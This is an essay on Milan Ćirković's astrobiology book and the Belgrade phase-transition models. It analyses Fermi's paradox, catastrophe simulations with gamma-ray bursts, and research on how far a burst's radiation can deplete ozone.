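# Milan Ćirković's The Astrobiological Landscape and the astrobiological phase transition

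## The Great Silence and the argument of the book

Astrobiology is the study of the origin, extent and future of life in the universe. It grew quickly after 1995, when astronomers began to find planets around other stars in large numbers. Astrobiologists also took up questions that had mostly been left to philosophers, such as what counts as life and how much we can infer from a single inhabited planet. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, wrote about these questions in *The Astrobiological Landscape* (2012). He and his Belgrade colleague Branislav Vukotić also developed a model of the Milky Way in which catastrophes repeatedly set life back. Once the catastrophes became rare, intelligence could arise in many places at about the same time. They call this change the astrobiological phase transition.

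An old puzzle lies behind both, the Great Silence, better known as Fermi's paradox. Nobody has found any sign of another civilization, although the Galaxy is old enough for one to have spread across it many times over. Fermi's paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?" In his literature review *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) credits Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight, with publishing the puzzle first. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler were among those who developed the argument in the 1970s and 1980s.

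### The timescales

Ćirković puts the Fermi–Hart timescale, the time one civilization would need to spread across the Galaxy, at 1 million to 100 million years. The low values come from Tipler's scenario of self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from the material of each planetary system they reach, so that their number grows exponentially. Without such probes the spread would take longer, but the time would still be short compared with the ages of planets, so the puzzle does not depend on them.

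Earth is about 4.46 billion years old. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2001 that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than that. (Ćirković's review gives 1.9 ± 0.7, the result of subtracting Earth's age from a median of 6.4 billion years.) Even at the bottom of Lineweaver's range, the typical Earth-like planet is 900 million years older than Earth, which is nine times the longest Fermi–Hart time. The oldest such planets formed more than 9 billion years ago. These figures are part of research on the Galactic habitable zone, the region of the Milky Way where astronomers think planets could support complex life because there are enough heavy elements to build rocky worlds and stellar explosions are not too frequent.

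We can infer a civilization's age from its planet's age only if intelligence takes roughly as long to develop elsewhere as it did on Earth, and if nothing interrupts the process. Ćirković concludes that the naive view must be wrong somewhere, because it implies that millions of planets should house civilizations billions of years old.

The observational half of the puzzle is less certain than the numbers. Ćirković concedes that, given the volume of space, it is still "an act of faith" to believe that the Solar System contains no alien artefacts. He relies instead on what he calls a weaker requirement, that no civilization is at present detectable from Earth by any means. That seems to match what astronomers have found so far. Whether it is surprising depends on what very old technology would look like and how thoroughly anyone has searched for it.

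### Which assumption to give up

Ćirković treats the paradox as an inference with five unstated premises, without which the size and age of the Galaxy would not contradict the silence. He keeps two of them throughout: naturalism, which rules out supernatural causes, and non-exclusivity, a rule of parsimony for choosing between explanations. The other three are realism, Copernicanism and gradualism, and he sorts the proposed answers by which of these they abandon.

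Giving up realism means answering that "they are here" and that our observations mislead us. In the zoo hypothesis, advanced civilizations have agreed to leave us alone and stay out of sight. In the planetarium hypothesis, the sky we see is an illusion somebody built for us. Ćirković calls these answers solipsist and includes them mostly for logical completeness, since hardly any observation could count against them. But he allows that another solipsist answer, Nick Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation, might be quite probable given some further assumptions about computing.

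The reply "they do not exist" gives up Copernicanism, the working assumption that Earth and humanity are typical and not specially placed. Typical does not mean random, since a random location in the universe would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies. Ćirković (2016), in *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind*, applies the assumption to time as well, so intelligence on Earth should have taken about as long to appear as the median for intelligence anywhere. The best-known version of the "they do not exist" reply is the Rare Earth hypothesis of Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, who think that microbes are common but complex life is very rare.

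Copernican reasoning can go badly wrong when its premises are false. Ćirković (2012) opens *The Astrobiological Landscape* with an example from H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. Astronomers of Wells's day believed that planets further from the Sun were older. If Mars was older than Earth and otherwise typical, its inhabitants should be more advanced, so Wells's Martians have better machines. The reasoning was sound, but it relied on a false theory of planet formation. The argument now depends on Lineweaver's ages as heavily as Wells's did on the supposed age of Mars, although the evidence for Lineweaver's ages is far better.

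Gradualism is the assumption that conditions for life change slowly and evenly, so the chance of intelligence grows with time. Charles Lyell brought it into geology in the nineteenth century with the motto that the present is the key to the past. Without this assumption, one can say that other civilizations "have been prevented" from arriving or showing themselves so far. This is neocatastrophism, the view that sudden large catastrophes have shaped the history of life, here applied to the whole Galaxy. Neocatastrophic explanations include nuclear self-destruction, permanent totalitarianism, swarms of hostile probes, and the phase-transition hypothesis, in which some physical process such as gamma-ray bursts (brief, very energetic flashes of radiation from dying or merging stars) repeatedly resets evolution on many planets.

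Ćirković thinks gradualism is by far the easiest of the three to give up, because other sciences have already moved away from it. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues traced the extinction of the dinosaurs to an impact from space. In cosmology, the Big Bang replaced the steady-state theory, which was thoroughly gradualist. I don't dispute either example, but they are not enough for his argument, which requires that catastrophes held back life on most planets of a galaxy until recently. That is a much larger claim than the well-established one that catastrophes have changed the course of life on one planet.

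Another reason to prefer a physical catastrophe to a sociological one is that self-destruction accounts for the silence only if it happens to practically every civilization. Ćirković objects that this requires many local causes, acting independently, to produce the same result every time. If a million civilizations arose before ours and 99.9% of them destroyed themselves, a thousand would be left, and one is enough to fill the Galaxy. A gamma-ray burst, by contrast, would be a single cause acting on many planets at once, regardless of their inhabitants' politics.

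This is a good argument, but it has two limits. First, it holds only if civilizations are numerous. If only ten had ever arisen, and each had a 90% chance of destroying itself, there would be no survivors about a third of the time. Second, the causes may not be independent. If every technological species discovers the same dangerous physics before it can leave its planet, the same outcome everywhere would not be a coincidence. Ćirković adds in a footnote that humanity has survived for more than sixty years with nuclear weapons, which is slight evidence against universal self-destruction. This evidence is very weak, because a society that had destroyed itself would not be around to observe the outcome. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places and times with observers can be observed. Ćirković himself appeals to this effect when he warns that Earth's record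 may understate natural hazards.

The phase-transition answer is also harder than gradualism to reconcile with the assumption that we are typical, because, as Ćirković admits, it places us in "a rather special epoch" of Galactic history. His 2016 essay suggests that this conflict is less severe if very advanced civilizations take nearly the age of the universe to emerge, since they can then be absent now and still be common when averaged over all time. That seems coherent, though it applies the Copernican assumption to the whole of cosmic history and not to the present moment.

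Ćirković restated the scheme in his book *The Great Silence* (2018). According to CERN Courier's 2018 review, also titled *The Great Silence*, he kept the three classes and added a fourth, "logistic" answers, in which physical, economic or metabolic limits stop civilizations from expanding. He also rated each answer by how fully it would resolve the puzzle. The reviewer found the answers strange, since each sounded crazy, very unlikely or insufficient by itself, but accepted that the puzzle makes it necessary to take some of them seriously.

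The astronomer Jason Wright was less willing to accept the strongest form of the puzzle. Wright (2018), in *Milan M. Ćirković*, notes that the book asserts, almost without argument, that some ancient civilizations would by now dominate the energy budget of the whole Milky Way and that we could hardly have failed to notice. He thinks structures that capture nearly all of a star's light may be rare for practical reasons, and that searches have barely begun. He points out that Ćirković himself likes to quote the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's remark that nobody has found extraterrestrial civilizations because nobody has really looked. Wright also notes that the book relies on Lineweaver's Galactic habitable zone with little indication of how widely astronomers accept it.

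These objections to the framing seem to me the most serious, because they apply before we choose between realism, Copernicanism and gradualism. If the Galaxy could hold old civilizations that our instruments would miss, we don't need a catastrophe to explain the silence. These objections have less force against the narrower question of why nobody has settled the Solar System, though even there the evidence is weaker than the word "fact" suggests.

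### The nine chapters

The 2012 book covers much more than the Great Silence. In the introduction, which also opens the Serbian edition, *Astrobiološki pejzaž*, Ćirković says he wants to raise questions more than answer them. He defends half-baked ideas as a better source of novelty than finished systems, and he compares astrobiology today with cosmology between 1929 and 1965, when it was turning from speculation into a science.

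The first chapter explains what astrobiology is. Chapters 2 to 4 deal with cosmology, and their central theme is observation selection effects. The introduction lists several puzzles that astrobiology and cosmology share. One is the Davies–Tipler argument, which holds roughly that a universe with an infinite past should already be full of intelligent life. Another concerns Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that form by chance fluctuation and, in some cosmological theories, would outnumber those that evolved. Chapter 3 introduces the astrobiological landscape, and chapter 4 discusses what Ćirković calls the Archipelago of Habitability, which involves theories of many universes.

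Chapters 5 to 8 share a different theme, the continuity thesis. The historian of science Iris Fry formulated it as the assumption that no unbridgeable gap separates inorganic matter from living systems, and that life is very likely to emerge under suitable physical conditions. Ćirković extends it, with some caution, to biological and perhaps cultural evolution. Chapter 5 presents astrobiology as a natural extension of Darwinism. Ćirković says that biologists speak of "life" but in practice mean life on Earth, and he wants to know how far Darwin's theory applies beyond Earth.

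Chapter 6 sets the thesis against Rare Earth, and the 2009 review gives a version of the argument. If someone holds that life arose naturally but with a probability of, say, 10<sup>-100</sup>, an opponent can reply that a supernatural origin is more plausible, since no one can be that certain of naturalism. Ćirković grants that Rare Earth escapes this objection for microbes, because its proponents think them common, but he raises it against their view of noogenesis, the origin of intelligence on a planet. The objection is not decisive, because in a large enough universe even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere, and whoever asks about it will necessarily live where it happened. The earlier chapters are devoted to this kind of selection effect.

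Chapter 7, "SETI and its discontents", concerns the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Ćirković's targets include the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who argued in 1964 that the search was misguided because the chance of finding humanoids elsewhere is negligible. Ćirković answers that Simpson conflated being humanoid with being intelligent or able to communicate. Humanoid bodies may well be a tiny fraction of all possible forms, but nobody has shown that intelligent or communicating beings must be humanoid. The chapter also covers Brandon Carter's argument that intelligence is probably rare.

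Ćirković defends SETI as an aim but criticises how people pursue it. The biologist Laura Kelly, in *'The Astrobiological Landscape' by Milan M. Ćirković* (2014), a review for the Astrobiology Society of Britain, reports that he regards the Drake equation as "a rough and trivial rule of thumb". The equation estimates the number of communicating civilizations by multiplying factors that range from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilization. He would rather search for traces of large-scale engineering than wait for messages. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, rejects the equation too in *Reinventing SETI* (2025), but he also rejects Fermi's paradox.

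Chapter 8, on the natural and the artificial, takes its subtitle from "The Domain of Arnheim", Edgar Allan Poe's story of a man who spends a fortune on an artificial landscape. The chapter belongs to the part of the book on continuity, which would place cultural products on the same line of development as biological ones. In the last chapter, Ćirković asks whether astrobiology might become a "neo-Copernican synthesis".

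The reception was friendly. Cambridge University Press (2012) quotes Guy Consolmagno, who found the book accessible to other astronomers and especially valued its twenty-one pages of references, and Lineweaver, who called it "probably the best book on the philosophical implications of life in the universe". Publishers choose favourable quotes, so these are weak evidence of what either reviewer thought overall. Kelly's review is more informative. She found the book enlightening, but warned that biologists without a background in cosmology would probably not follow some of the arguments, because Ćirković describes many of the cosmological works he relies on only briefly or not at all. That is a real drawback in a book meant to bring the disciplines together.

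### The landscape

The book's unifying idea is meant to be the astrobiological landscape of its title. *Astrobiological landscape*, a companion article (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2012), defines this as the set of viable evolutionary histories of life in a particular region of space. The article develops the idea by analogy with phase space in physics, which contains every state that a system could be in. For a gas, one point in phase space fixes the position and momentum of every particle, and the gas traces a path from point to point as it changes.

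Biologists have a similar concept, morphospace, in which each axis measures a feature of form and each point is a possible body. In Ćirković's account, Simpson was mistaken about regions of morphospace. Ćirković and Vukotić present the landscape as a complement to morphospace. A morphospace shows which forms are possible, whereas the landscape consists of histories, of which Earth's is only one, so timing matters. Life might stay microbial for ten billion years on one planet, while on another, animals could evolve and then be wiped out by a nearby explosion.

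Ćirković and Vukotić insist that this is a working concept and not only a metaphor. They hope it will give numerical models a firmer basis, since critics often name the lack of such models as the main weakness of astrobiology. The definition alone is not enough to build a numerical model. Physicists can calculate with a phase space because they also have equations of motion, which determine where a system goes next. A set of possible histories has no such equations, and the definition does not specify how probable any history is or how long its stages last. A modeller has to supply those probabilities and durations, along with a rule for how often catastrophes strike and how many planets each one affects. Ćirković and Vukotić did this in a series of articles separate from the book's philosophical argument, and those articles put the phase transition in numerical form.

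## The phase-transition model, step by step

The Belgrade articles take their rule for how often catastrophes strike from James Annis's *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999). Annis began with the roughly 300 gamma-ray bursts that reach Earth each year from all over the sky. By his count, the observable universe holds about a billion galaxies, so each galaxy should have a burst about every 3 million years.

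Annis, an astrophysicist at Fermilab in Illinois, thought bursts had been more common in the past. The leading explanation at the time was colliding neutron stars, whose numbers follow the history of star formation, and star formation peaked about 10 billion years ago. He wrote the rate in one galaxy as

r(t) = r(0)e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

where r(0) is the rate at the start and τ is the decay time, after which the rate has fallen to 37% of its earlier value. He chose 2.5 billion years for τ and put the present at t = 15 billion years. An average of one burst per 3 million years makes 5,000 bursts over that time, and the formula fixes how they spread out: about one every 500,000 years at the beginning and one every 200 million years now. (Annis gives 220 million in one place and 200 million in another.)

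He then assumed outright that every burst kills most land life throughout the Galaxy, and compared the interval between bursts with the time intelligence needs to evolve. He allowed about 100 million years for land animals to become complex enough and another 100 million for intelligence to follow. His evidence was that birds and mammals have brains about ten times heavier than those of fish and reptiles of the same body mass, and that mammals needed only 70 million years to produce intelligence once the dinosaurs were gone. He rejected the full 400 million years that life has been on land as an overestimate.

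So both figures are about 200 million years. Annis compared the result to water turning to ice. Once a suppressing force drops below a threshold, the process it had prevented happens everywhere at about the same time. In this model, civilizations have not reached us because they have had only the time since the last burst, not the full age of the Galaxy.

The match depends heavily on τ, which is poorly known. Ćirković and Vukotić use 5 billion years, double the earlier value. None of the articles redoes the sum with that value, but if we do so and keep Annis's 5,000 bursts and 15 billion years, the present interval falls from 200 million years to about 19 million. It would not reach 200 million for almost another 12 billion years, so the phase transition would happen then rather than now.

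A short interval also makes our existence hard to explain. If bursts come at random every 19 million years on average, the chance of 200 million years without one is about 1 in 35,000. Ćirković was aware of this kind of problem, and his 2003 essay *Cosmic Irony* repeats the astronomer Ray Norris's warning that catastrophes must not "overkill", since we are here.

Even Annis's own τ poses a difficulty, because 200 million years is only an average. If the bursts are random, some gaps are much longer than others, and his figures imply that four or five gaps of at least 200 million years have already passed. The first most likely began more than 2 billion years ago. Annis doubts that a burst would destroy an advanced civilization, so one such gap would have been enough if some planet already had land animals. His explanation would have worked better with the figure he rejected, 400 million years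 for intelligence, because the expected number of sufficiently long gaps then drops below one.

### The 2008 simulation

*Astrobiological Phase Transition* (Ćirković 2006), a one-page abstract, extended Annis's idea to any regulation mechanism, meaning any process that repeatedly destroys or sets back life on many planets. A full article with the same main title (Ćirković and Vukotić 2008) added numbers using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for unknown quantities and calculates the results.

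Ćirković and Vukotić begin with a billion stars in the Galaxy's thin disk, and take the disk to be exactly 10 billion years old. Planets form at dates that follow Lineweaver's age distribution. For each planet the computer draws a noogenesis time, the time that intelligence would take to appear there without interruption, between 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> years. Bursts then occur at random, less and less often, with τ set at 5 billion years. Each burst has a probability Q of resetting any given planet's progress toward intelligence. They count the planets that have reached intelligence at least once, and leave out anything that might destroy a civilization afterwards.

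As a first approximation, Q is the chance that an average habitable planet lies within the lethal range of a burst. This single number also has to cover everything about how a burst harms life. A reset need not sterilize the planet. *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (Vukotić and Ćirković 2007) includes cases in which life survives but evolution turns so far from the path to intelligence that the new time needed to reach it is too long to matter. The 2008 article treats gamma-ray bursts as placeholders that some other large-scale catastrophe could replace.

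The model draws noogenesis times log-uniformly between 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> years, so each of the three tenfold ranges is equally likely. A third of undisturbed planets therefore reach intelligence within a billion years, and two thirds within 10 billion. The 2007 version used a uniform draw from 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> years, under which only about one planet in a million would reach intelligence within 10 billion years. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth. But the model cannot be evidence that intelligence is common, because the modellers assumed from the start that most undisturbed planets eventually produce it.

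The number of planets that have reached intelligence grows smoothly at low Q and in steps at high Q. When Q is close to 1, a burst sends nearly every planet back to zero at the same moment. No planet can reach intelligence in less than 100 million years, so hardly any do while bursts come more often than that. A longer gap lets all the fast planets finish together. With the 2008 draw, a gap of 200 million years is long enough for a tenth of the planets that exist at the time to reach intelligence.

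Ćirković and Vukotić interpret this in terms of three epochs. In the first, the Galaxy is dead. In the second, it has pockets of simple life, but catastrophes strongly suppress complex life and intelligence. The phase transition follows, and in the third epoch one or several very large civilizations fill the Galaxy. This scheme comes from a sketch, not from the simulation, and they call the length of the transition "completely speculative", though they expect it to be similar to the Fermi–Hart timescale. They also write that the Galaxy had no high-complexity life about 100 million years ago. Dinosaurs were alive on Earth then, so "high complexity" has to mean something like technological intelligence.

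The sketch places the start of the transition in our past, though according to the article it may still lie ahead. In *The set of habitable planets and astrobiological regulation mechanisms* (2010), Vukotić places it in the future. He distinguishes catastrophes that can sterilize part or all of the habitable zone from local ones, and finds that at most about one habitable site in a hundred reaches high complexity. In a galaxy with a billion habitable sites, that could still be up to about ten million.

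With so many planets, some could escape every burst by chance, which is another problem for the model. Suppose Q is 0.9 and each burst affects each planet independently. The chance of escaping five bursts is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000, so 10,000 planets out of a billion would escape all five. If the bursts were 200 million years apart, those planets would have had about a billion years without interruption, and roughly a third of them would have produced a civilization that could fill the Galaxy. At Q = 0.99 the expected number of escapes is 0.1, so the explanation works only if Q is very close to 1 or there are many more bursts. Assuming independence also favors the model, because planets in a sheltered region would escape repeatedly.

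### The age of civilizations

Ćirković and Vukotić support their answer to Fermi's paradox by plotting how long planets took to reach intelligence after they formed. As Q increases, fewer planets take longer than Earth's age, and practically none take much longer. They conclude that this effectively removes the paradox.

I don't think this plot can show that. The paradox concerns how long ago civilizations arose, which depends on when their planets formed as well as how long they took to develop. A planet that formed 9 billion years ago and took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilization would appear right next to Earth in the plot, but its civilization would now be 4.5 billion years old. The absence of very long times isn't surprising either, because the simulated disk is only 10 billion years old. No time in the plot can be much more than twice Earth's age, regardless of catastrophes.

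Ćirković and Vukotić have also read the plot in two ways. In 2008 they emphasised that Earth lies close to the most common value, which they took as support for Copernicanism. In *Astrobiological Landscape and Neocatastrophism* (2009), they point out that the peak lies at longer times than Earth's. They infer that Earth is among the first planets to reach intelligence and that the number of such planets will increase suddenly within about a billion years. This second reading fits the lack of detected civilisations better, but it makes Earth early and so less typical.

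We can estimate the dates directly for the simplest version of the model, which *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević 2009) used against Brandon Carter's argument that intelligence is rare. This version has a million planets, all 12 billion years old, and log-uniform noogenesis times from 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> years. At high Q, the number of inhabited planets stays level for about a billion years at a time and then jumps. According to the 2009 review, there are 200 catastrophes in all. With τ at 5 billion years, there is one every 23 million years at the start and one every 250 million years now. The present interval is close to Annis's again, but only because there are a twentieth as many catastrophes as his average rate would give.

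With so few catastrophes, long gaps between them come early. A gap of 110 million years will more likely than not begin within the first 1.5 billion years, and about 5,000 of the million planets need no longer than 110 million years to reach intelligence. So even if every catastrophe reset every planet, thousands of planets would probably have reached intelligence more than 10 billion years ago. If planets formed gradually, as in the 2008 version, this would happen later, but Lineweaver's oldest planets are more than 9 billion years old. The steps in the results are real and show that shared catastrophes make the histories of different planets correlated, but they don't show that the first step was recent, as it would have to be to explain the Great Silence.

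### The predictions

The 2008 article makes seven specific predictions:

- Nobody will find traces of societies much older than ours anywhere in the Galaxy.
- Nobody will detect signals or large-scale activity from other galaxies, where catastrophes have declined on roughly the same schedule, at least until humans are close to building or joining a galaxy-wide society.
- SETI will succeed in less than the Fermi–Hart timescale.
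- The societies it discovers will be about as old as ours.
- Better fossil evidence will confirm that the average risk of extinction on Earth has fallen over time.
- Simple life will turn up almost everywhere, from Mars and Europa to other planetary systems.
- Most extinction events on Earth will turn out to coincide with Galactic catastrophes, whose radiation should have left traces on less eroded surfaces such as the Moon's.

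The first two predictions are also what we would expect if we were alone. The third allows up to 100 million years, so no one can test it in practice. Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge that Rare Earth also predicts abundant simple life. A falling risk of extinction could have local causes, such as a decline in asteroid impacts. The fourth prediction is more distinctive, but we would need to find another society to test it.

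The last prediction seems to me the most useful because researchers could test it without finding any aliens. It is also demanding. The earliest of the five largest known extinctions happened about 440 million years ago. At Annis's present rate, we would expect only two or three bursts since then, so bursts alone could not account for most of Earth's extinctions. Other Galactic catastrophes would have to cause the rest.

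### The cellular automaton

These simulations give the number of planets with intelligence at each time, but not where the planets are or how far a civilization has spread. Ćirković and Vukotić accept that Fermi's paradox is a problem about space. The 2006 abstract had already proposed using probabilistic cellular automata to represent space. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every time step, a rule updates each cell's state based on its current state and the states of its neighbours. In a probabilistic automaton, the rule gives only the probability of each change.

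Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, modelled the Galactic habitable zone as a flat ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs (about 20,000 to 33,000 light-years) from the Galactic centre. They divided the ring into roughly 2 million cells, with 100 cells to the kiloparsec, so each is about 33 light-years across. A cell can have no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilization. Each time step represents a million years, and they averaged the results of ten runs. Gamma-ray bursts and supernovae reset cells at a rate that follows an estimate of the Galaxy's star formation history. The typical times for the other changes are given below.

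| Change in a cell | Typical time |
|---|---|
| No life to simple life | 1 billion years |
| Simple life to complex life | 3 billion years |
| Complex life to a civilization | 600 million years |
| Spread of a civilization to a neighbouring cell with life | 110 million years |
| Loss of a civilization, leaving simple life | 20 million years |

The first three values roughly match Earth's history. No such record exists for the last two, and the authors relied on published discussions of global catastrophic risk for the dangers to complex life and civilization.

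Civilizations first appear in significant numbers about 3 billion years ago. By about 500 million years ago, every run has at least one connected cluster of civilizations spanning the full width of the ring. But most clusters are small, typically around 300 light-years, and the largest are porous, with about half the cells inside their outlines unoccupied. Simple life is the most common state at late times. Over the last 2 billion years, civilizations occupy only a small fraction of the ring's volume, which Vukotić and Ćirković regard as consistent with what we observe.

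The 2012 explanation, that civilizations arose long ago and have missed us, differs from the one in 2008. The 2008 article predicted that interstellar archaeology would never become a meaningful discipline, but if civilizations have existed in numbers for 3 billion years, there should be plenty of remains much older than our civilization. Individual societies might still be young, since a typical one lasts only 20 million years. But 150 such lifetimes fit in succession into 3 billion years, and all of those societies could have left something behind. The authors say that their model adds catastrophes but essentially confirms earlier work by Geoffrey Landis and Osame Kinouchi, in which expansion leaves empty pockets and we happen to live in one. They admit the drawback that some activities of advanced civilizations should be visible across large interstellar distances.

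Much of this result comes from the last two rows of the table, one of which is the rate of spread. At 110 million years per cell, a civilization would need 44 billion years to cross the width of the ring. Annis allowed about 1,000 years per light-year, more than 3,000 times faster. The clusters that do cross the ring must therefore have formed mostly from civilizations with separate origins, unless the spread in the simulation is quicker than the table suggests. Vukotić and Ćirković describe their choice as conservative, but a conservative test of Fermi's paradox would assume faster spread, because slow spread weakens the puzzle from the start.

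The assumed loss of civilizations matters even more. A cell that loses its civilization goes back to simple life and needs 3.6 billion years to produce another. If we ignore both spread and bursts, a cell would hold a civilization for 20 million years out of every 3.62 billion, or about 0.6% of the time, which alone would keep the occupied volume small. The table's 20 million years covers local causes of loss, including self-inflicted ones, while the model treats bursts and supernovae separately. Ćirković objected to self-destruction as an explanation because it relies on many separate local causes, yet such causes account for much of the low occupancy here.

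It would help to see the same model without bursts, or with faster spread. Vukotić and Ćirković say they still have to test how sensitive the results are to each input. An early programming error gave them one accidental test by making civilizations arise too readily, by about half an order of magnitude, and they call the outcome encouraging. But that test didn't cover how civilizations spread or end.

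A later model does vary the two inputs that matter most, the time for colonization and the time between catastrophes. In *Advanced aspects of Galactic habitability*, Đošović, Vukotić and Ćirković (2019) left out the map and followed 1,000 sites over 10 billion years in steps of 10,000 years. They tried 14,641 combinations of the two inputs, each ranging from 10,000 to 10 billion years, and averaged 100 runs for each combination. A catastrophe in this model only returns a civilization to complex life, which is a milder effect than in the 2012 model.

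The outcomes range from no civilizations to a Galaxy full of them. When catastrophes are frequent, almost no site has a civilization at any given time. When colonization dominates, it takes off 3 to 4 billion years into the run and reaches most of the available sites within another billion, so the Galaxy would have filled up more than 5 billion years ago. If both times are longer than about 100 million years, civilizations are common even without much colonization, because sites recover faster than catastrophes strike. Đošović and colleagues note that catastrophes prevail over most of the range they examined, which they see as a possible solution to Fermi's paradox. However, the size of that part depends on the range they chose and does not measure how probable the values are. Catastrophes in this model also strike each site separately, so it no longer includes the Galaxy-wide resets that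 Annis began with.

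## Whether gamma-ray bursts can reset life across the Galaxy

Annis's explanation and the high-Q simulations both require a single burst to set life back on nearly every planet in the Galaxy. Whether a burst can do this depends on how its radiation affects a planet's atmosphere, how far away that effect can occur, and how well life recovers.

### The harm and its range

Gamma rays don't reach the ground on a planet with a thick atmosphere like Earth's. They break up nitrogen molecules in the stratosphere, and the freed nitrogen combines with oxygen to form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in two steps:

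NO + O<sub>3</sub> → NO<sub>2</sub> + O<sub>2</sub>

NO<sub>2</sub> + O → NO + O<sub>2</sub>

The second step releases the nitric oxide again, so the same molecule can destroy more ozone. With less ozone, more of the Sun's UVB light reaches the surface and damages DNA. Most of the harm from a ten-second burst therefore comes from this added UVB over the following years.

Thomas, Jackman and colleagues (2005) were the first to compute this effect, in *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*. In their model, a typical burst 2 kiloparsecs (about 6,500 light-years) from Earth reduced average ozone by 35% worldwide and by up to 55% at some latitudes, and the global loss stayed above 10% for more than five years. Losing half the ozone roughly triples the UVB at the surface, and UVB increases of only 10–30% can kill many organisms, including the phytoplankton at the base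 of the marine food chain. They concluded that widespread extinctions were likely, although they had to extrapolate from the sensitivity of modern species.

Astronomers have since discovered that the afterglow of a burst can contain photons of much higher energy than the 2005 model included. In *Gamma Ray Bursts*, Thomas, Atri and Melott (2020) added these photons for a burst at the same distance. The total energy more than doubled, but the peak ozone loss rose only from about 40% to 44%, partly because the extra photons deposit their energy higher in the atmosphere and partly because ozone loss grows only as roughly the cube root of the energy received.

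*Astrophysical and Astrobiological Implications of Gamma-Ray Burst Properties* (Scalo and Wheeler, 2002) gives a much larger range. Its best-known figure is 14 kiloparsecs, nearly twice the distance from Earth to the Galactic centre, for complex cells on a planet with an atmosphere as thin as Mars's. For bacteria on such a planet, the range is 1.4 kiloparsecs. For a planet like Earth, the paper gives 11 kiloparsecs, assuming that about 1% of the burst's energy reaches the ground as a flash of ultraviolet light.

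These distances are longer mainly because Scalo and Wheeler asked when a burst would cause significant DNA damage in exposed organisms. They wrote that they were not specifically concerned with mass extinctions. Their threshold for complex cells is 0.5 kilojoules per square metre, one two-hundredth of the energy in the 2005 ozone model. If the cube-root rule holds at such low energies, that dose would remove about 6% of the ozone.

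This damage also can't be a reset, because they estimate that doses above the threshold have reached Earth every 2–4 million years, or at least 1,000 times in the history of life. If each had restarted evolution, animals could not have evolved here. They thought that direct mutations from a burst probably matter little, since the flash ends long before a mutation can spread through a population, and that lasting changes to the atmosphere should matter more. Ozone loss is therefore the main mechanism, and 2 kiloparsecs is the better estimate of the range.

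Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledged in 2008 that the size of the lethal zone was controversial, but the paper they cited for the smaller estimate, *Superluminous supernovae* (Thomas, Melott and colleagues, 2007), is about supernovae. Thomas and colleagues modelled an exceptionally bright supernova from Eta Carinae, a massive star 2.3 kiloparsecs away that may be close to exploding. They set aside the possibility of a gamma-ray burst because the star's axis points well away from Earth. They found no serious threat from the supernova, but this doesn't show how far away a gamma-ray burst could be lethal. The relevant evidence is the 2005 ozone model, which Ćirković and Vukotić also cite.

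At the other extreme, Galante and Horvath, in *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, calculated a radius of "biological influence" of up to 150 kiloparsecs, which is larger than the Galaxy, although influence is again a weaker condition than extinction.

| Event | Harm | Distance (kiloparsecs) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray burst | Loss of about a third of the ozone | 2 | Thomas and colleagues, 2005 |
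| Gamma-ray burst | DNA damage to bacteria, thin atmosphere | 1.4 | Scalo and Wheeler |
| Gamma-ray burst | DNA damage to complex cells, thin atmosphere | 14 | Scalo and Wheeler |
| Gamma-ray burst | DNA damage from ultraviolet, Earth-like atmosphere | 11 | Scalo and Wheeler |
| Gamma-ray burst | "Biological influence" | 150 | Galante and Horvath |
| Ordinary supernova | Serious threat to the biosphere | 0.01 | Thomas and colleagues, 2007 |
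| Superluminous supernova | Loss of about a third of the ozone | 0.0003 | Thomas and colleagues, 2007 |

Even the longest of these ranges would not produce a Galaxy-wide reset, because bursts emit radiation in narrow jets. Scalo and Wheeler discuss jets that cover between 0.1% and 1% of the sky, so a single burst can strike at most about 1% of the Galaxy's planets, however far away its radiation can kill. A circle with a radius of 2 kiloparsecs covers about 6% of the habitable ring in the 2012 cellular automaton, so a burst with that range would strike at most about 0.06% of the ring's planets, whereas the phase-transition model needs a Q close to 1.

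Because their jets are narrow, bursts hit different planets at different times. Narrow jets don't change how often an average planet is hit, since for every burst that points towards it, hundreds point elsewhere. The steps in the 2008 simulation came from resets that nearly all planets shared, which beamed radiation can't cause. Cosmic rays from a burst might spread more widely, but Thomas and colleagues left out the most energetic ones in 2005 because it was uncertain whether bursts produce them.

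### How often a burst strikes a planet

Without shared resets, bursts could still hold back intelligence if they struck each planet often enough. Scalo and Wheeler scaled the burst rate to a galaxy's blue light, which comes largely from young, massive stars. They chose this over Annis's average over all galaxies because the average galaxy can be much fainter than the Milky Way. In their middle estimate, a burst in the Milky Way points towards us about every 1.8 million years.

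Most of those are too far away to strip much ozone. From their figures, we can calculate that a burst within 2 kiloparsecs points at Earth about every 175 million years in the middle case. If star formation across the universe has declined more steeply, the interval is about 1.15 billion years. Gonzalez (2005), in *Habitable Zones in the Universe*, estimates 170 million years for bursts within 3 kiloparsecs, which is consistent with this range.

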